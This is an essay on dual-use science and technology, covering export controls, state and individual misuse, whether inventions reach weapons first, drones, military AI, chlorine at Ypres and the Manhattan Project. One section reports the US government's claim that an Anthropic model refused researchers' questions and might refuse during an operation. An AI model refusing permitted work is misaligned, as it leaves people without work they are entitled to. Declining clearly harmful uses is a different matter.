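# The dual-use problem: how new science becomes weapons, and how misuse by individuals differs from misuse by states

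## What does "dual use" mean?

Knowledge or technology is dual use if it can serve both peaceful and destructive ends. The term covers physical goods such as chemicals and machines, as well as software, scientific findings and practical know-how. Governments use it when they decide which exports need a licence. Scientists and ethicists use it in a slightly different sense when they ask whether a piece of research could help somebody cause harm.

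The fermenter, a vessel in which microbes grow under controlled conditions, is an example of dual-use equipment. People use fermenters to brew beer and to produce insulin, vaccines, insecticides and ethanol, according to *Dual-Use Biological Equipment* (Shea, 2004), a briefing for the US Congress. A weapons programme can grow its bacteria in the same kind of vessel. Fermenters therefore appear in the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025), which some forty governments use to coordinate their export rules.

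Iraq's Al Hakam plant shows how hard it can be to tell one use from the other. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi officials told United Nations inspectors that the plant made protein for animal feed and a bacterial insecticide for crops. They handed over professionally made samples, according to the Middle East Policy Council. The United Nations (2003) later recorded that the inspectors saw dual-use capabilities at several such sites in Iraq but found no conclusive evidence at the time of a link to past weapons work. The inspectors needed four more years to establish that Al Hakam was the centre of Iraq's biological weapons programme and had mass-produced anthrax bacteria since 1989. They had been suspicious partly because the plant had design features that animal-feed production did not need. Once Iraq admitted the plant's purpose, the inspectors' commission decided to destroy it, the Federation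 of American Scientists reports.

### Civilian and military, beneficial and harmful

Export officials and arms-control negotiators use "dual use" for things with both civilian and military uses. EU law defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology that can serve both civil and military purposes. The list includes nuclear materials, lasers, computers and navigation equipment, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. In the early 1980s, when Iraq was building its weapons programmes, no international agreement covered trade in dual-use equipment, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by the UN inspectors of UNMOVIC. The EU adopted its first common legislation in 1994 and replaced it in 2009 and again in 2021, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2021). The phrase "dual use" may not be much older than the 1994 legislation. *Dual-use,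 quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* (Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens, 2026) traces the phrase back only to 1993, in a text whose writers already took the idea for granted. Technologies with both uses are much older, such as the bows that medieval people used for hunting and war.

Dual use in this older sense is not inherently bad, and defence ministries often want it. Tucker (2010) points out in *Double-Edged Innovations*, a study of emerging biological and chemical technologies, that policymakers promote transferring civilian technology to the armed forces because it makes conventional weapons cheaper.

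The second sense, beneficial and harmful, took hold in the life sciences after 2001. Early that year, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive vaccine to control mouse populations reported that a genetic change had unexpectedly turned a mild mouse virus into one that killed even vaccinated animals. That autumn, somebody posted anthrax spores to targets in the United States. According to Rappert's *The Dilemmas of Dual-use Research* (2007), even analysts who worried about biology's weapons potential had until then shied away from controls on research findings. Their proposals dealt with dangerous materials, early warning and the public health response.

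In October 2003, a US National Academies committee led by the biologist Gerald Fink released a report that shifted the focus to how the methods and knowledge from advanced research might help someone make a biological weapon. The report, the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (printed volume dated 2004), recommended that reviewers look in advance at seven classes of experiment. Its introduction gives the arms-control definition of dual use, civilian technology with military uses, but also describes biotechnology as something that people can use "legitimately for human betterment" or misuse for bioterrorism. The report was influential, and the World Health Organization said little about dual use until after it appeared, according to *Antipodal Biosecurity?*, a comparison of US and Australian oversight.

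The new sense of the term brought a new kind of moral problem. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of synthetic biology, quotes a widely used formulation in which a single piece of research with both good and bad uses poses a dilemma for the researcher because of what other people might do with it. The biologist means no harm, but a stranger might steal the organism or misuse what the paper describes.

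The two senses of "dual use" are distinct, because military uses and harmful uses are not always the same. In *Limits of Dual Use*, a 2018 exchange of letters in Issues in Science and Technology, an ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania considers a poxvirus that kills everyone it infects. Its malign uses are obvious, but its military uses are much less so, because an army couldn't control the virus after releasing it, though an apocalyptic sect might not care about that. Drugs for post-traumatic stress, by contrast, have a clear military use in treating soldiers, but an effective drug benefits soldiers and civilians alike. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens give a similar example from quantum technology, a brain scanner that looks for blast injuries in service personnel.

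Some cases fit neither sense well. Between 1997 and 2000, in a project called Clear Vision, American researchers set out to recreate the small bombs that the Soviet Union had designed to spread biological agents. The US government said it needed to know how to protect Americans from them. Critics could see the project as offensive and a possible breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. According to an essay in The Conversation, the case illustrates a third distinction, between offence and defence, and which side a project falls on depends partly on the observer.

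Governments have meanwhile blurred the distinction between the first two senses. The US definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (the US export regulations), covers civil items that also have terrorist, military or mass-destruction applications. EU rules now require a licence for surveillance technology that a buyer is likely to use for internal repression, which needn't involve an army. The Australian CDC's *SSBA* fact sheet (2026), on security-sensitive biological agents, starts from a definition broad enough to cover all of these uses, technology with both peaceful and "malevolent" purposes. "Destructive" is a better word than "malevolent", because a country may build weapons for legitimate self-defence.

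### Actors, skills and accidents

A state actor is a government or a body working under its orders, even one that looks civilian from outside. Biopreparat, for example, was a Soviet organisation that worked on biological weapons under civilian cover from 1972 until at least 1992. A non-state actor is a person or group acting without a government's orders. Non-state actors range from lone individuals to organisations like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that recruited university-trained biologists and chemists, amassed a fortune, and released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

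An insider is a person who misuses access, skill or materials that an employer legitimately gave them. Early in the anthrax case, US officials suspected an insider, saying that a US-based microbiologist had most likely carried out the attacks with a strain from a culture collection, according to *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism* in Issues in Science and Technology. Insiders blur the distinction between states and individuals, because one person acting alone may start with training and materials that a government paid for.

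How much such a head start helps depends largely on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. The weapons researcher Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, quoted in AFCEA's *Biotechnology*, thinks that expertise in working with biological agents matters more than the technology. Organisms have to stay alive through every stage, even with a new technique. Fink's committee leaned the other way in 2003, writing that the information was easy to find on the internet and that both the equipment and the expertise were available around the world. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, a published method helps a stranger much less than it seems to, whereas the committee's view implies that the spread of biotechnology has already put the means within reach of many more people.

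A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, spreads through most of an economy and keeps improving. Almost every general-purpose technology is dual use, but many dual-use items have narrow uses. The EU's control list covers both nuclear materials and computers. Few firms would notice a complete ban on trade in nuclear materials, whereas a ban on trade in computers would affect nearly all of them.

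Misuse also differs from accident because it requires someone who intends harm. In a 2014 accident, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention risked infection with anthrax because an incomplete laboratory procedure had left spores alive. Gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, carries both risks when the organism is a dangerous pathogen. They need different precautions, because better containment reduces accidents but does not stop a reader from copying a published method.

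### Does the concept get history wrong?

A common complaint is that the term covers too much. Tucker concedes that a hammer can be a tool or a murder weapon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has published the view that nearly all modern biotechnology qualifies and that the term is therefore "really not very useful". Tucker proposes counting only innovations that would add to the destructive power already available. That seems sensible, but what counts as dual use then depends mostly on this threshold, and people will disagree about where it lies.

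The more serious complaint is that saying someone has "weaponised" a science implies that the science was once peaceful. An essay on neuroscience, also in The Conversation, argues that neuroscience never was. The modern field took shape after the Second World War with military funding, at universities such as MIT and Harvard and at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research. The institute's neuropsychiatry department originated the idea of studying the brain's anatomy and physiology together with psychology. American clinical neurology goes back to the Civil War.

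The essay adds that the same work can often both help and harm. The US defence research agency DARPA funds devices that connect the brain to machines. These may give wounded veterans better artificial limbs, but the same technology lets a person pilot a drone. Even ordinary medicine is ambiguous in the military, since a doctor who heals a soldier also makes that soldier fit to fight again. The essay argues that the dual-use framework hides a political question about which research gets funded.

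This is a good argument about neuroscience, and it probably holds for much of physics, because physicists have worked on government weapons projects almost continuously since the Second World War. It works less well for bacteriology. Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch made their discoveries in the nineteenth century, and German saboteurs drew on them in the First World War to infect the Allies' horses. This is close to what the word "weaponise" implies, that a peaceful science was later turned into a weapon. So whether a science was peaceful first has to be settled field by field.

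In *The Limits of Dual Use* (2018), Mahfoud, Aicardi and colleagues suggest dropping the binary and having regulators name specific harmful uses in the political, security, intelligence and military domains. In one of the published replies, an arms-control scholar at the University of Bradford welcomes greater precision in the first three domains but would keep "dual use" for chemical and biological weapons, because people have used the term for so long that changing it would only confuse them.

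A better defence of the dual-use framework than habit is that controls act on uses, so they can work whatever a technology's origins. The Biological Weapons Convention bans agents in types and quantities that have no justification for peaceful purposes, a test that doesn't depend on who invented what. An official who wants to keep a fermenter out of a weapons plant needn't know whether brewers or soldiers had fermenters first. In Iraq, UN inspectors monitored imports of dual-use goods and judged the arrangement very successful, although they had powers of access that few inspectors will ever have again. Even the neuroscience essay accepts that the framework may have some immediate practical value.

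The defence works better for goods than for whole fields of research. The beneficial and military uses of the brain-machine device may share a laboratory, a budget and sometimes the same experimental subjects, which makes them hard for an official to separate. *Dual-use decision making* offers a partial solution, which is to look at the institutions that make a use possible, because a finding has less potential for good or ill if no organisation can exploit it.

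### Two claims

People often claim that the most advanced technologies reach weapons first. They sometimes cite the biologist Matthew Meselson, whom Fink's committee quotes. Meselson warned in 2000 that people had exploited every major technology, from metallurgy to nuclear energy, for hostile purposes as well as peaceful ones. But that is a claim about eventual use, not about which use came first. Single examples don't settle the order either, because they go both ways. Chinese armies had turned the chemistry of fireworks into "fire arrows" by the tenth century, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, while the microwave oven came out of wartime radar.

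The other claim is that individuals and small groups pose a different problem from states. Governments designed export controls with states in mind. Shea explains that a state usually wants weapons in bulk and buys on a large scale, so the controls can still work if officials miss a single purchase. A lone attacker may need only a little, and can buy it in their own country, where export rules don't apply. Fear of such attackers grew quickly after 2001. President George W. Bush said in 2002 that even "weak states and small groups" could attain a catastrophic power to strike great nations. Eight years later, Tucker thought terrorist use of cutting-edge biology or chemistry unlikely, because most groups lack the money and skill and prefer weapons they already know.

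## Do new technologies really reach weapons first?

People who say that new technology reaches weapons first can mean different things. Some mean that the first use of a new technology is usually military. Others mean that armed forces get the most advanced version before anyone else, whoever invented it. Others mean, as Meselson did, that every major technology eventually ends up in war. The same technology can support one of these claims and contradict another. For example, two bicycle makers invented the aeroplane without government money, yet by 1918 the best aeroplanes were warplanes.

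New technologies do not generally reach weapons first, though some famous ones did. The idea that the military has the most advanced version of a technology was fairly accurate for the United States around 1960 but is much less so now. Nearly all technologies do eventually find military use, but mostly because armies use almost everything that civilians use.

### First uses, with dates

The table gives the event as well as the year because a technology's demonstration, sale and working service can be decades apart. The last column is a judgement, and a historian could dispute several entries.

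| Technology | First civilian use | First military use | Who had the best early versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine gas | Bleaching cloth, 1780s | Gas attack at Ypres, 1915 | Industry |
| Aeroplane | Wright brothers' flight, 1903; scheduled passengers, 1914 | US Army purchase, 1909; Italian bombing in Libya, 1911 | Private inventors, then armed forces from 1914 |
| Radar | Ship detector demonstrated, 1904; routine use after 1945 | British coastal warning stations, late 1930s | Armed forces |
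| Nerve agents | None; related insecticides on sale from the 1940s | German army programme, 1937; Iraqi attacks on Iranian troops, 1984 | Armed forces |
| Nuclear fission | Electricity from a reactor, 1951 | Atomic bombs, 1945 | Armed forces |
| Electronic computer | Census and business computing, 1951 | Code breaking, 1944 | Armed forces |
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | Laboratory method, 1973; insulin for patients, 1982 | Soviet weapons research, from the 1970s | Universities and companies |
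| Small drones | Radio-controlled models, 1930s; consumer quadcopters, 2010 | Practice targets for gunners, about 1940; hand-launched scouts, 1980s | Armed forces, until consumer quadcopters |
| Large language models | Commercial sale, 2020 | Pentagon trials, 2023 | Companies |

Civilian use came first for at least five of the nine technologies. The exact proportion means little, because a different selection would change it, but these cases show that weapons don't always come first.

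The US War Department tried to get the first aeroplane. It gave the scientist Samuel Langley $50,000 to build one, but his machine fell into the Potomac River in December 1903, nine days before the Wright brothers flew. When the Wrights offered the department their design in 1905, officials turned them down, and the Army didn't buy an aeroplane until 1909.

Nerve agents started in civilian research and went straight to an army. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for new insecticides in 1936 when he discovered tabun, which was far too poisonous for farmers to use. German firms had to report discoveries of military value, and the army soon took over the work. Germany stockpiled tabun but never used it in battle. Iraq was the first to do so, against Iranian troops in 1984, nearly fifty years after the discovery.

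Radar is the hardest entry to classify. In 1904 the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer demonstrated a device that detected ships by radio echo, which he hoped would prevent collisions. Neither shipping companies nor the German navy wanted it. Serious development began only in the 1930s, when governments feared bombers. Whether radar was a civilian or a military invention depends on whether one counts Hülsmeyer's demonstration or only working systems.

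In *Concluding Observations*, the closing chapter of an American Academy of Arts and Sciences study, Harris writes that governments developed nuclear technology for weapons and only later used it for civilian purposes, mainly energy and research. Biological and information technology were civilian first, and people recognised their destructive potential only after the legitimate uses were well established. Harris thinks this history affects how well governments can control each technology. National governments remain central to nuclear work, whereas universities, companies and individuals have the largest stake in biological and information technology.

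The contrast holds up well for biology but less well for information technology, as Harris partly concedes. "Civilian" describes who uses and improves computers today better than it describes their origins. The first computers broke codes and did calculations for the atomic bomb. British code breakers were using Colossus in 1944, and the US Army paid for ENIAC, finished in 1945, to calculate artillery tables.

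### Electricity came to war early and changed it late

The date of a technology's first military use is a poor guide to when it changes war. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, argue that general-purpose technologies affect armed forces broadly but late. Such a technology brings many modest improvements to every branch, whereas a new weapon brings one large change to a single branch. It also raises the output of the factories that supply the army. Most of the benefit arrives decades after the invention, because armed forces have to retrain people, reorganise and wait for other inventions that make the technology useful.

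Around 1900, commentators expected electricity to produce super-weapons. One publication predicted engines that would deliver shocks on the battlefield, and the inventor of the Gatling gun thought a powerful electrical weapon would bring peace to the world. Instead, armies used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio and firing guns.

The first military uses of electricity came quickly. The French used searchlights during the Prussian siege of Paris in 1870, and the British navy introduced electric firing in the early 1870s, according to the draft paper *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021). But by 1914 only about half the British battle fleet could fire its guns electrically from one central point. Radio followed a similar path. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless sets by 1900, but Germany did not have a fully radio-equipped air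 force until 1938. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

Ding and Dafoe also argue that armed forces gain most when a strong civilian industry supports them. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100, so the Army struggled to keep its electricians. It had also wired its coastal forts for direct current, but eventually switched to the alternating current that civilian power companies used.

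The comparison between Britain and Russia is the best part of Ding and Dafoe's case. Russian forces pioneered radio jamming in combat in 1904, and their navy had advanced electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and in 1914 its army suffered a disastrous defeat at Tannenberg partly because it could barely communicate. The Germans listened to its marching orders. Poverty and bad organisation might also explain Russia's weakness, so Ding and Dafoe look at submarines too, which had few civilian uses and needed only a small group of skilled people. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarine warfare. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels, and one Russian class sank eight in 1916 and 1917.

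The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one technology, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge. Some of their dates also exaggerate the delay. Their draft illustrates the late adoption of electric gun firing with the electrically powered miniguns of the Vietnam War, but nobody had developed these weapons before the 1950s, so armies could not have adopted them before then. The radio dates are better evidence, since the equipment existed and officers resisted it.

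Electricity fits the claim that major technologies are eventually used in war. It mattered enormously to armed forces, but mainly in communications and aircraft factories. Almost every major technology has been used in war if that includes lighting a fort, but some have not been used as weapons. Recombinant DNA has been around for more than fifty years, and although Soviet scientists worked on it for weapons, there is no known case of an army using a genetically engineered organism in war.

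### The cases people remember

The belief that weapons come first probably comes largely from selection bias, the error of drawing a general rule from examples picked because they fit it. The atomic bomb, radar and nerve gas are famous because they became weapons or helped win a war. Someone who starts from a list of weapons and traces each one back will always find a military use.

Scholars can overlook important technologies too. The draft by Ding and Dafoe cites a review of 60 military innovations, drawn from 73 books and articles, that never mentions electricity. Failed predictions are also easily forgotten. In the 1930s the British Air Ministry, worried by rumours of a German "death ray", asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to look into one. He thought it unlikely and said that radio detection was more promising. Histories of the war routinely cover radar but give the death ray only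 a brief mention.

A fairer test would be to list important inventions, chosen without regard to war, and check who used each one first. The list would include the contraceptive pill, the refrigerator and the bicycle, none of which began as a weapon.

Secrecy biases the record in the opposite direction. Britain kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, so for thirty years most people thought ENIAC was the first electronic computer. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ worked out public-key cryptography, which now protects online payments. American academics published the idea a few years later, and GCHQ kept its own work secret until 1997. Other military firsts may still be secret. But the GCHQ case also shows that a government can have an idea first and do very little with it.

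### Who gets the best version?

Armed forces are more likely to have the best version of a technology when they pay for most of the research. *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (Sargent and Gallo, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, puts US defence research and development (R&D) at 36% of the world total in 1960 and 3.1% in 2019. Each figure is calculated by multiplying three other shares.

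| | 1960 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| US share of world R&D | 69% | 30% |
| Federal government's share of US R&D | 65% | 21% |
| Defence share of federal R&D | 81% | 49% |
| US defence R&D as a share of world R&D | 36% | 3.1% |

Total US R&D grew sevenfold after inflation over the period, so these shares imply that defence research grew by roughly a third. Its share fell partly because research in other countries and in American companies grew much faster, and partly because the government narrowed its definition of R&D from 2017.

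The share has probably fallen slightly further since 2019. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that the world spent about $3.8 trillion on R&D in 2024. The Defense Department committed $93.2 billion to R&D in the 2024 financial year, about 2.5% of that total, according to Instrument Business Outlook's *Federal R&D Obligations for the NIH Decline in FY24*. This percentage is not strictly comparable with the 2019 figure, which also includes the Energy Department's work on nuclear weapons.

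These numbers cover only one country's armed forces. China does not publish a full account of its military research, so outsiders cannot say what share of world R&D all armed forces fund. Governments are spending more on defence research again. The OECD found that defence R&D budgets rose by 11.5% in the EU and 17.9% in Japan in 2024, even as total government R&D budgets fell across its member countries.

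The average also covers large differences between fields. In engineering, the Defense Department is still the dominant funder, according to War on the Rocks. Nobody sells stealth bombers or ballistic missile submarines to the public, so armed forces have the best ones. The claim that militaries have the most advanced version of a technology has become weakest in fields with big civilian markets. Sargent and Gallo list artificial intelligence, computer processors, robotics, software and advanced materials. Companies in these fields reinvest their sales revenue in the next product and attract competitors who do the same, and no defence ministry's budget can match that cycle.

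Civilian use of a military technology is called spin-off. The usual example is the microwave oven, which came out of radar research. The US wartime research office spent $128 million of its $457 million budget on radar and ways to counter it, more than on any other category, according to the draft by Ding and Dafoe. When armed forces adopt a civilian technology, it is called spin-on. The Army's switch to alternating current was an early case.

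Many technologies move back and forth between civilian and military development. The transistor came from Bell Labs, whose main job was to develop telephone systems for AT&T. The US Army Signal Corps then played an important part in developing it, civilian electronics firms spread it widely, and armed forces bought the resulting products. Whether the transistor counts as a civilian or a military technology depends on which stage one looks at.

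### Drones

Civilians and the military have each led the development of small drones at different times. Hobbyists flew radio-controlled model aircraft in the 1930s. Reginald Denny, a Hollywood actor who ran a model-aircraft shop, then sold the US Army radio-controlled targets for its gunners to practise on. By the late 1980s American troops had small hand-launched reconnaissance drones, long before the public could buy anything comparable.

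After 2010 the direction changed again, as consumer quadcopters moved from civilian use into war. They were cheap, partly because phones had already brought down the price of cameras and sensors, and they flew themselves well enough for a beginner to use. Ukrainian volunteers used off-the-shelf drones to find targets for artillery after Russia's first attack in 2014, and by 2017 the Islamic State group was dropping small munitions from them in Iraq. After the full-scale invasion of 2022, both armies used them in vast numbers. Drones now account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

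The richest armed forces were slow to follow. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that his department had failed to field drones "at scale and speed", according to Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge*. He let colonels and Navy captains buy and test commercial drones, and told the services to treat small drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft. Ukraine already had a separate drone service by then, and Ryan (2026), in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, notes that both Ukraine and Russia set up such organisations before the United States announced its own. He also quotes the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, who says that drones are sometimes outdated before the army has finished buying them.

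Drones seem to contradict the idea that armed forces get the best version of a technology first. The US military had excellent large drones for decades, but it lacked millions of cheap ones and an organisation that could replace them every few months. The consumer electronics industry was already good at making cheap devices in large numbers and replacing them quickly.

### AI

Military money helped create artificial intelligence as a field. The US defence research agency DARPA paid for much of the early academic work from the 1960s. But companies built today's large language models and sold access to them from 2020. The Pentagon started testing them in 2023, and in 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

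Some of the resulting uses are mundane. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a pilot in which AI will help manage classified information, and a memo blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The pilot fits Ding and Dafoe's prediction that AI would matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support than in weapons themselves.

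Other plans do concern weapons and vehicles. In October 2026 the US Army ordered faster work on autonomous artillery and other fires, combat vehicles, supply boats and reconnaissance, aiming to field them by the 2028 financial year, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

The largest organisational change is the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. It would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. The DefenseScoop report *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets 1 October 2027 as the date the command will begin operating. The department plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

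The command doesn't exist yet, and its powers are uncertain. The president can set up a command without a new law, but the separate budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need one, and the Senate must confirm the commander. Support in Congress looks shaky, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The November memo suggests the defence secretary could get round this by delegating powers he already has.

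Hegseth named the preparatory work Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle that he said an outnumbered English army won with a new technology, the longbow. But English archers had already beaten the French with the longbow at Crécy in 1346. The comparison with drones still holds for a different reason, because both cases depended on the number of trained people using a cheap weapon that already existed.

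Ding and Dafoe thought that AI's main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s if AI followed the timetable of electricity. That timetable now looks too slow, though their argument about the order of events has held up better. Armies can install software much faster than they could rewire a fleet, and language models took only about three years to go from commercial sale to Pentagon trials. But trials and contracts are not widespread adoption, and the Pentagon, which admits it was slow to buy small drones, may well be slow to reorganise itself around AI.

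### When the supplier sets conditions

The armed forces now buy AI from companies with other customers, so they can end up in disputes with suppliers over how the technology may be used. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Hegseth had the company designated a supply chain risk, which lets the government bar contractors from using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. He issued the formal determination on 3 March 2026.

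Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation against the company for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

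The government's best argument was about reliability. Its lawyers cited an agency where Claude had turned down researchers' questions, and a possible military operation that Anthropic considered a breach of its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The court found that fear reasonable and held that the law did not require hostile intent by the company, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought it did.

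Critics of the decision say that the government punished a company for its safety policy. In October, 17 former national security officials who had served under presidents of both parties asked the court to reconsider. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found the reasons afterwards, and that other developers would now hesitate to limit how customers use their models. They also pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills, and might lose access to some of the best technology available by excluding the company.

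Both sides have a point, since a commander can't plan around a tool that may refuse an order, and a company that will sell for any lawful purpose has given up most of its say over how a general-purpose tool becomes a weapon. Neither problem arose with the atomic bomb, because the US government owned the programme. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and a think tank aligned with President Trump was urging the judges to refuse. Unless Anthropic wins, contractors that rely on its models for government work face legal risk and may have to replace them.

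## Why do states turn new science into weapons?

States usually turn new science into weapons because they fear that a rival will do it first. To act on that fear, a government has to learn what the science makes possible, often from a scientist who comes forward uninvited. Its armed forces have to be willing to pay for performance almost regardless of cost. The state also has to gather money and people on a large scale, often in secret, which few private groups could do.

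A state's willingness to pay matters most when a technology is immature. Early versions tend to be expensive and unreliable, and may beat existing alternatives in only one way. Most civilian buyers will wait for something cheaper, but an army may want that one advantage enough to buy them anyway. In 1962 the US government bought almost every integrated circuit that American firms made, at about $50 each, mostly for missiles and spacecraft. By 1968 the average price had fallen to a little over $2, and civilian buyers bought most of the output.

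All four mechanisms contributed to the chlorine attack at Ypres in 1915 and to the atomic bomb, though in different proportions.

### Haber and chlorine

Before the First World War, the chemist Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia using nitrogen from the air, and the engineer Carl Bosch turned it into an industrial process. Manufacturers use ammonia to make both fertiliser and explosives. When the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, the process kept the army supplied. Historians commonly say that Germany would otherwise have run out of munitions in 1915.

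Haber volunteered for military service in August 1914, but the army began looking into chemical weapons without him. In September, after the German advance failed at the Marne, the chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, set up a committee of scientists, industrialists and officers to study them. The first two irritants the army tried had little or no effect. Falkenhayn then decided to use lethal substances, and Haber, who had since joined the committee, proposed chlorine.

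At this stage, the German army was worried mainly about the stalemate in the trenches and its shortage of ammunition. Fear of the enemy's chemists was a minor motive, although French troops had fired irritant grenades in August 1914, which Haber later cited in Germany's defence.

Many senior officers disliked the idea of using gas, and international agreements of 1899 and 1907 restricted poison in war. Haber thought that releasing gas from cylinders got around the ban on delivering it in projectiles, according to *Scientists and War* (Crowley, 2004), a report of a lecture by the historian Daniel Kevles.

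On 22 April 1915, after the wind had spoiled seven earlier attempts, German troops released about 150 tons of chlorine along six kilometres of front near Ypres in Belgium. By one count the gas killed about 1,000 soldiers and injured 5,000, while the magazine ChemistryViews gives more than 1,100 dead and 7,000 injured. The Germans captured 60 guns and a good deal of ground, but the high command had expected little of the gas and so had not prepared enough reserves to go further.

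The attack established Haber as a military scientist. The Kaiser promoted him from staff sergeant to captain, and from early 1916 his institute worked almost entirely for the army, which paid for all of that work. In October 1916 it had 77 scientists and engineers and just over 100 support staff. A year later it employed about 1,500 people, and by the end of the war about 2,000. The private foundation that had funded the institute in peacetime could not have supported work on this scale.

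Germany's lead did not last. Britain had a chemical warfare committee by May 1915, and the United States put some 700 chemists to work after it joined the war in 1917. Fear of falling behind now drove both sides. By 1918 about half the shells Germany fired and a third of those France fired contained chemicals. Gas did not decide the war, but by a widely used estimate it killed roughly 90,000 soldiers and injured 1.3 million over the whole conflict. Crowley gives a much lower total of 560,000 casualties.

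Haber foresaw this problem. In 1917 he told General Erich Ludendorff that using mustard gas, a new and worse agent, made sense only if Germany could win within a year, before its enemies copied it. Germany used it that July but did not win, and a year later France was making its own.

### Fission, from $6,000 to $2 billion

In Berlin in December 1938, Otto Hahn, who had served in Haber's gas units, and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled the Nazis to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch then calculated that the splitting released an enormous amount of energy.

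News of nuclear fission reached American physicists in January 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, feared that Germany would build a bomb and tried to persuade other physicists to keep such results secret. He also helped Albert Einstein write a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Roosevelt's friend Alexander Sachs presented that October, according to the official history *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010). Here the scientists approached a government that had not asked for a weapon.

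Roosevelt set up a committee, which in February 1940 obtained $6,000 for research materials. In 1939, even Enrico Fermi, who was working with Szilard on the first reactor experiments, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb".

The fall of France made the threat more urgent. In June 1940 the science administrator Vannevar Bush needed less than ten minutes to persuade Roosevelt to create a new committee for defence research. In 1941 two American reviews of the uranium work gave no assurance that a bomb would be ready in time to affect the war. But in July a British committee, building on calculations by Frisch and another refugee, Rudolf Peierls, reported that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Britain was fighting for survival and did not have the resources for a full programme.

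In October Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost. A scientific committee estimated that producing the uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. Roosevelt gave his approval in January 1942, after the United States had entered the war. In March he wrote that time was "very much of the essence", and the Army took over that summer.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1% of American spending on the war (Wellerstein, 2013, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project*). The Army could have saved money by waiting to see which production method worked best, but it paid for several at once and began building factories before engineers had solved all the problems.

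The state's power to gather people was just as important. The Manhattan Project had 125,310 workers at its peak in June 1944, more than sixty times as many as Haber's institute at its largest. Turnover was high, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the project before the end of the war, or roughly one American in 250. He cites estimates that the Soviet project later used about 600,000.

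Very few of the American workers knew what they were making, and most politicians didn't know either. Congress approved $800 million for the project when only seven or eight of its members knew about it, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Harry Truman did not get a full briefing while he was vice president. He received one on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after Roosevelt's death made him president.

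### Why the work continued

American fear of a German bomb peaked in the middle of 1942. In June the physicist Arthur Compton warned Bush that Germany might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about the German project. He assumed that German scientists knew what the Americans knew, and he also ran a laboratory that stood to gain from a faster programme.

He was right about how much the Germans knew. But at about the same time, the German authorities concluded that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They kept a modest research programme. Both countries had capable physicists and powerful enemies, so the different outcomes came largely from different judgements about cost and time. The United States was also much richer, and its factories were not under attack.

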